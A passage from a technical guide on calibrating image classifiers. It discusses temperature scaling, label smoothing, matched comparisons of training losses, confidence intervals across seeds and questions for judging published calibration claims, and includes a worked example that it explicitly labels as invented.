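Minderer and colleagues found this pattern in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was strongly underconfident on clean images. Before temperature scaling, its ECE fell as the distortion grew stronger. After they fitted a temperature for each network on clean ImageNet images, its ECE rose with the distortion, as it did for every other family.

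EfficientNet was also the only family trained with label smoothing, so Minderer and colleagues trained another EfficientNet several times, with different amounts of smoothing. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing always gave a lower ECE than none, and the best amount depended on how distorted the images were. With scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of distortion. They conclude that label smoothing shifts a network's confidence much as a temperature does, but the size of the shift isn't tuned for calibration. For calibration, they recommend training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards.

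This is a good reason to scale before judging a loss or an architecture, but it applies less to someone who has to classify blurred photographs. In the invented example, that user is better off with A unscaled, because scaling would raise its ECE from 0.3% to 7%.

### Evidence from newer networks

Newer image classifiers have made this conflict more common, because several are underconfident on familiar data. Hekler and colleagues tested three of these, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, along with three older networks. On ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, the ECE of the newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, while that of the older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

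A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images can undo this lucky cancellation. At the two strongest levels of distortion, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. On ImageNet-V2, temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration but improved ConvNeXt's. It worsened ConvNeXt's calibration only on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an older network misclassified them. Two of the older networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, were better calibrated with scaling on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

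Hekler and colleagues still recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling. Scaling greatly improves its calibration on familiar images, and even on badly changed ones, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones after scaling. The lucky cancellation also may not carry over to other tasks. After Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to recognize skin lesions, distorting the images raised ECE along with the error rate, as it does for older networks.

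Users can also choose a more cautious temperature without collecting labelled examples of the change they expect. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the images on which they fitted the calibrators. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. For single networks, calibrators fitted with the textures gave the best-calibrated probabilities on real changes, such as a new scanner or a different hospital, but on several data sets they had a higher ECE on familiar images. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse, and scaling each member before averaging worked better.

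Their experiment is also a good example of an equal data budget. Energy-based calibration, an earlier method, needs such unrelated images, and its developers had reported that it outperformed ordinary calibrators. Roschewitz and colleagues considered that comparison "unfair" because only energy-based calibration had used the extra images. When the other calibrators used the same images, the differences were no longer statistically significant, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well.

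Another approach is to fit a new temperature for each kind of change. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) does this by cross-validation on the test set, separately for each data set and level of distortion. The resulting scores show how good each method's probabilities could be if someone had labels for the distorted images. A user facing an unexpected change wouldn't have those labels, so the scores don't show how well the method would perform in use. To predict that, researchers should fit the temperature on familiar data and keep it fixed.

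### The better system and the better loss

Some networks do have to go into use as they are. A user may have no labels for a network that someone else released, or may not be allowed to alter a medical device after its approval. But a developer who wants to ship a single, ordinary network can still use a fitted temperature. The last layer of most classifiers computes

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of features, W the weights and b the offsets. Dividing W and b by T divides every logit by T. The developer can make this change once before release, and the user receives a network of the same size and speed that needs no extra step. A developer who compares losses at T = 1 because the network "will be deployed as trained" is usually describing a choice.

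Raw outputs can also be the subject of the research. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) studies whether networks are calibrated without any correction. It splits the problem in two by noting that the ECE on test data is at most the ECE on training data plus the difference between them. Fitting a temperature afterwards would change the quantity being studied.

For most papers that propose a loss, the right comparison depends on the claim. With two networks and a temperature for each, there are four possible comparisons:

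| | Cross-entropy at T = 1 | Cross-entropy with fitted T |
|---|---|---|
| **New loss at T = 1** | Which is better for someone who will not calibrate? | Can the new loss replace temperature scaling? |
| **New loss with fitted T** | Little use, since only one side has a temperature | Did the new loss teach the network more? |

Comparisons before and after calibration can give different answers within one experiment. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, at T = 1, combining label smoothing with an entropy reward gave the lowest ECE on changed data in seven of eight tasks. On two of them, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. No consistent advantage remained after post-hoc calibration. The combined loss is therefore worth considering for someone who can't calibrate, but its lower ECE at T = 1 isn't evidence that the networks learned more about the images. A lead that remained after both temperature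 scaling and a more flexible calibrator would be evidence of that.

Barfoot and colleagues report three of the four results needed for these comparisons. On the heart scans, the baseline's ACE was 0.136 without a temperature and 0.102 with one, and the soft penalty reached 0.073 without one. This supports using the soft penalty instead of a temperature when calibration matters more than a small difference in accuracy. The missing result is the soft penalty with a temperature, so it is unknown whether the penalty would also help a hospital that fits a temperature anyway.

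Xie and colleagues compare the methods only at T = 1, which is enough to show that EUA-Cal gives better-calibrated raw outputs than the losses they tested. But they also claim that EUA-Cal preserves information about uncertainty that ordinary training loses. This claim is about what the network learned, so testing it requires comparing the methods after applying temperature scaling to each.

Someone choosing between two finished systems can ignore where an advantage comes from. A more accurate architecture or a larger training set counts in a system's favor, even though it would spoil a comparison of losses. Calibration may also not decide the choice. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can pass doubtful images to a human at a fixed cost. They compared two networks from one family. The larger had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher, and it cost less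 to use even when the user passed as many as 70% of the images to a human.

Many papers that propose a new loss both recommend it to practitioners and explain how it changes what a network learns. These papers should report every method's scores at T = 1 and with a temperature fitted for that method. Reporting both requires no further training.

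## A matched comparison from start to finish

Suppose a paper reports that a new loss lowers the test NLL on CIFAR-100 from 0.90 to 0.77. The 0.90 comes from a cross-entropy network with an old recipe and no temperature scaling, while the network with the new loss had a newer recipe and a fitted temperature. To find out how much of the 0.13 improvement comes from the loss, a researcher has to retrain networks with both losses under the same conditions. All numbers in this comparison are invented.

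### Decisions before the first run

The researcher first writes down the question of whether the new loss gives a lower NLL than cross-entropy when both use the same training recipe, equally large searches and separately fitted temperatures. They also record that NLL after scaling will decide the comparison, and the smallest lead that would matter in practice, such as 0.01. Fixing these in advance keeps them from switching later to whichever score favors the new loss.

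The researcher next splits the 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training the networks, 2,500 for choosing settings and epochs, and 2,500 for calibration. The 10,000 test images stay untouched, and both losses use the same splits. By the p/(2m) approximation, the error from fitting one temperature on 2,500 images adds only 0.0002 to the NLL. Structured vector scaling has 200 parameters with 100 classes, and without its penalties it would add about 0.04. The researcher should therefore choose the calibrator before deciding how many images to hold back for it.

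Both losses then get the same architecture, augmentation, optimizer, batch size and number of epochs. Each loss gets 16 configurations, which cover learning rate, weight decay and, for the new loss, its strength.

For each loss, the researcher selects the configuration and epoch with the lowest NLL on the 2,500 selection images after temperature scaling. If a selected learning rate lies at the edge of its range, the researcher widens the range and gives both losses the same number of extra trials.

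The researcher retrains each winning configuration with five new seeds, since the best run of a search is partly lucky. The researcher then fits a separate temperature for each of the ten networks on the calibration set. After that, the researcher scores the networks on the test images for the first and only time, with and without the temperatures. If the researcher adjusts the loss after seeing these scores, the adjusted loss needs new test images, because testing again on the same ones would use them for selection.

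The whole comparison takes 32 search runs and 10 final runs.

### Dividing the reported gain

To find out where the original 0.13 came from, the researcher also trains models with each loss using the old recipe. Scoring every combination of recipe, loss and temperature is called a factorial design. Here it gives eight scores from only four kinds of training run, because fitting a temperature requires no retraining.

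| Recipe | Loss | NLL at T = 1 | NLL with fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Old | New loss | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| New | Cross-entropy | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| New | New loss | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The new recipe lowers the old baseline's NLL from 0.90 to 0.84, a fitted temperature lowers it to 0.79, and the new loss lowers it to 0.77. The loss therefore gives 0.02 of the total gain of 0.13, or about 15%.

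This division depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher changes the loss first, the NLL falls from 0.90 to 0.83. The new recipe then lowers it to 0.78, and adding the temperature lowers it to 0.77. The loss now accounts for 0.07 of the reduction and the temperature for only 0.01. Both reduce overconfidence, so whichever comes first accounts for the improvement that either could have made.

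Averaging over all six possible orders would credit each change with 0.043, exactly a third of the total gain. The average doesn't depend on the order, but it doesn't much help anyone decide whether to use the loss. Someone using the new recipe gains 0.02 by switching to the new loss if they fit a temperature, and 0.06 if they don't. If the paper claims that the loss adds something to existing methods, the loss should be added last.

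The researcher should rerun the old baseline instead of copying the 0.90 from an earlier paper. Otherwise, the recipe's share will include the effects of differences in code and data splits. That share also includes the effect of any tuning the old baseline never got.

### Testing the remaining 0.02

The five final runs of each loss gave these NLLs after scaling:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
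|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| New loss | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

For n paired differences with mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

d ± t · s/√n

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.776 for five pairs. The standard deviation is 0.0158, so the standard error s/√n is 0.0071 and the interval is 0.020 ± 0.020, or about 0.000 to 0.040.

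The interval just excludes zero (its lower end is 0.0004), but it would have run from −0.006 to 0.042 if the last difference had been −0.01 instead of 0.00. Rounding the scores to two decimals could have changed that difference by as much. The data suggest a small advantage for the new loss, but they don't show that it reaches the 0.01 the researcher had called worthwhile.

More seeds would help. The table shows the half-width of the interval if the standard deviation stayed at 0.0158, and the smallest p-value that a two-sided sign test can give, which happens when every seed favors the same method.

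| Seeds | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the interval | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Smallest sign-test p-value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

Many papers use three to five seeds. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports paired differences over three seeds with t-intervals and sign tests, and notes that the sign test's p-value cannot go below 0.25.

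Another option is the bootstrap, which redraws the observed differences with replacement many times and measures the spread of the resulting means. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a paired version for small improvements, because differences between runs can change which model comes out ahead. But with very few seeds, the simplest bootstrap interval is too narrow. Five differences allow 3,125 equally likely redraws, and the middle 95% of their means run from 0.008 to 0.032, which makes the improvement look much more convincing than the t-interval does. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) sensibly treats such intervals, computed from four seeds, only as a description of those runs, and prints all four results so that readers can see whether one run drives the mean.

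Pairing narrows the interval only if the paired runs have something in common. In the early-stopping study, runs with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the training data in the same order. Using the same seed number is not always enough. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reanalyzes a comparison of two training methods in which both methods used the seed numbers 42 and 123. The correlation between the methods' scores was 0.878 for runs with the same seed number and 0.876 for runs with different ones. A paired interval is still valid in such a case if the researcher fixed the pairs in advance, but it is usually wider than an unpaired one.

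The interval covers only the variation between seeds, because all ten networks share the same splits and test images, and the searches ran only once. If the difference in NLL between the two losses, averaged over seeds, has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images, the choice of 10,000 test images adds a standard error of 0.005, not much less than the 0.0071 from the seeds. The result also comes from only one data set and one architecture.

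Nor does the interval show whether the lead would survive a more flexible calibrator.

### The table to print

A paper could report the whole comparison in one table:

| | Cross-entropy | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| NLL at T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| NLL with fitted T (standard deviation) | 0.79 (0.019) | 0.77 (0.010) |
| Brier score with fitted T | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| ECE at T = 1 | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| ECE with fitted T | 1.7% | 1.6% |
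| Fitted T, lowest to highest | 1.38–1.45 | 1.08–1.13 |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Configurations tried | 16 | 16 |
| Settings searched | Learning rate, weight decay | Learning rate, weight decay, strength of the loss |
| Final seeds, not used in the search | 5 | 5 |

The fitted temperatures explain most of the lead at T = 1, since they show that the cross-entropy networks were clearly overconfident and the others only slightly. The caption should give the number of images in each split, the selection rule and the interval for the paired difference. An appendix should list the score and temperature of every run, because readers can't work out a paired interval from two means and two standard deviations.

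### What public tools provide

Public code can save much of the work of building a baseline. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 83 baselines covering 19 methods and nine tasks. The paper notes that researchers who re-examine a group of papers often find that a simpler baseline works best and that the original comparisons had flawed protocols or too little tuning.

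Google's code repository *Uncertainty Baselines* (2020) is a useful check on whether a baseline is strong enough. Its instructions list an accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy WideResNet in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* reached 95.1%, perhaps partly because it trained on only 45,000 of the 50,000 training images. According to the instructions, the batch size often depends on the number of processor cores, so two people can run the same script with the same settings and still train with different recipes.

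The collection does not guarantee equal tuning. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, which announced the project, says every baseline was extensively tuned. But for CIFAR, ImageNet and the two text tasks, Nado and colleagues refer readers to each method's own paper for the details. They describe a search only for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that networks detect in retinal photographs. The search had two rounds of 50 trials, the second over a narrower range. They then retrained the best configuration on the training and validation images together, which left no validation images for fitting a temperature in the usual way.

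The repository's standard scores are accuracy, ECE and NLL, averaged over ten runs, with no separate score after temperature scaling. Comparing a new, temperature-scaled network with these scores repeats the mismatch in the invented paper. The code may also need some maintenance before use. According to a record from spring 2025, Google last changed it on April 29, 2025, and the project had 122 open issues and no stable release, although Google had not archived it.

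Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, present a newer library with temperature scaling built in. It records accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE during training and can save the best version of the network for each score. Its own ImageNet comparison shows that researchers still have to apply the tools evenly. The table gives results with and without a fitted temperature for a single vision transformer and a deep ensemble, but only one set of results for two cheaper ensemble methods, Packed-Ensembles and MIMO. Scaling left the NLL of the first two unchanged to two decimals, so the omission may not matter much, but it did lower the deep ensemble's ECE from 0.03 to 0.01. (The table labels these as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions.)

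For the stronger calibrators, researchers can use probmetrics, the code package that Berta and colleagues released with CalArena.

### Two papers from 2026

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* comes close to this procedure. It reports the search ranges and every method's NLL before and after scaling, with standard deviations. It also lists where its versions of older methods differ from the originals. For example, it adds the MDCA penalty only to cross-entropy, although the original MDCA experiments also used it with focal loss and label smoothing.

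Three choices could affect its smaller leads. Horowitz and Gal selected settings on two seeds and then reused both among the four seeds in the final evaluation, so some of the luck from the search carries over. This helps the methods with the most configurations, and NeSCal had far more than label smoothing. They also chose each network's epoch by NLL before scaling, which can put a loss at a disadvantage if its networks become overconfident late in training. Finally, they fitted the temperatures on the same images they had used for selection, but this hardly matters with one parameter and 5,000 images.

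Horowitz and Gal tested whether the results were consistent across data sets, not whether they were significant within each one. After scaling, NeSCal had a lower NLL than focal loss in all eight image and tabular settings, which gives p = 0.008 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Eight wins out of eight give this p-value regardless of their size, and in one setting the NLL differed by only 0.0002. They call these tests exploratory because several settings share a data set.

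The evidence for the larger leads is stronger. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, the published means and standard deviations give an unpaired 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.10 for NeSCal's lead over cross-entropy.

Tripodi and colleagues tuned their methods less evenly in their lung-nodule study. They tuned the strength of evidential learning's penalty separately for each architecture but took the focal-loss baseline's settings from an earlier study. The baseline still had the lowest average ECE after scaling, and the unequal tuning makes this result more convincing. They fitted the temperatures on validation scans they had also used in training. They used these scans to set the class weights for the uncertainty-driven methods, and they trained every method, including the baseline, with early stopping, which normally relies on validation scores. A separate calibration set would have avoided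 this overlap.

### Questions for a published claim

- Did the researchers train the baseline themselves with the new method's recipe, or copy its score from an older paper?
- How many configurations did they try for each method, and did they tune the baseline's learning rate?
- Did they use the test data to choose settings, epochs or the calibrator?
- Did every method get its own temperature, fitted on the same held-out examples?
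- Does the new method still lead in NLL or Brier score after scaling, and is it at least as accurate?
- How large is the lead compared with the differences between seeds, and were those seeds new?
- Does the paper claim that the loss is convenient for people who won't calibrate, or that it teaches the network more, and did the researchers run the comparison that fits the claim?

If the researchers have published the labels and their networks' logits for the held-out and test examples, a reader can fit any missing temperatures in a few minutes.
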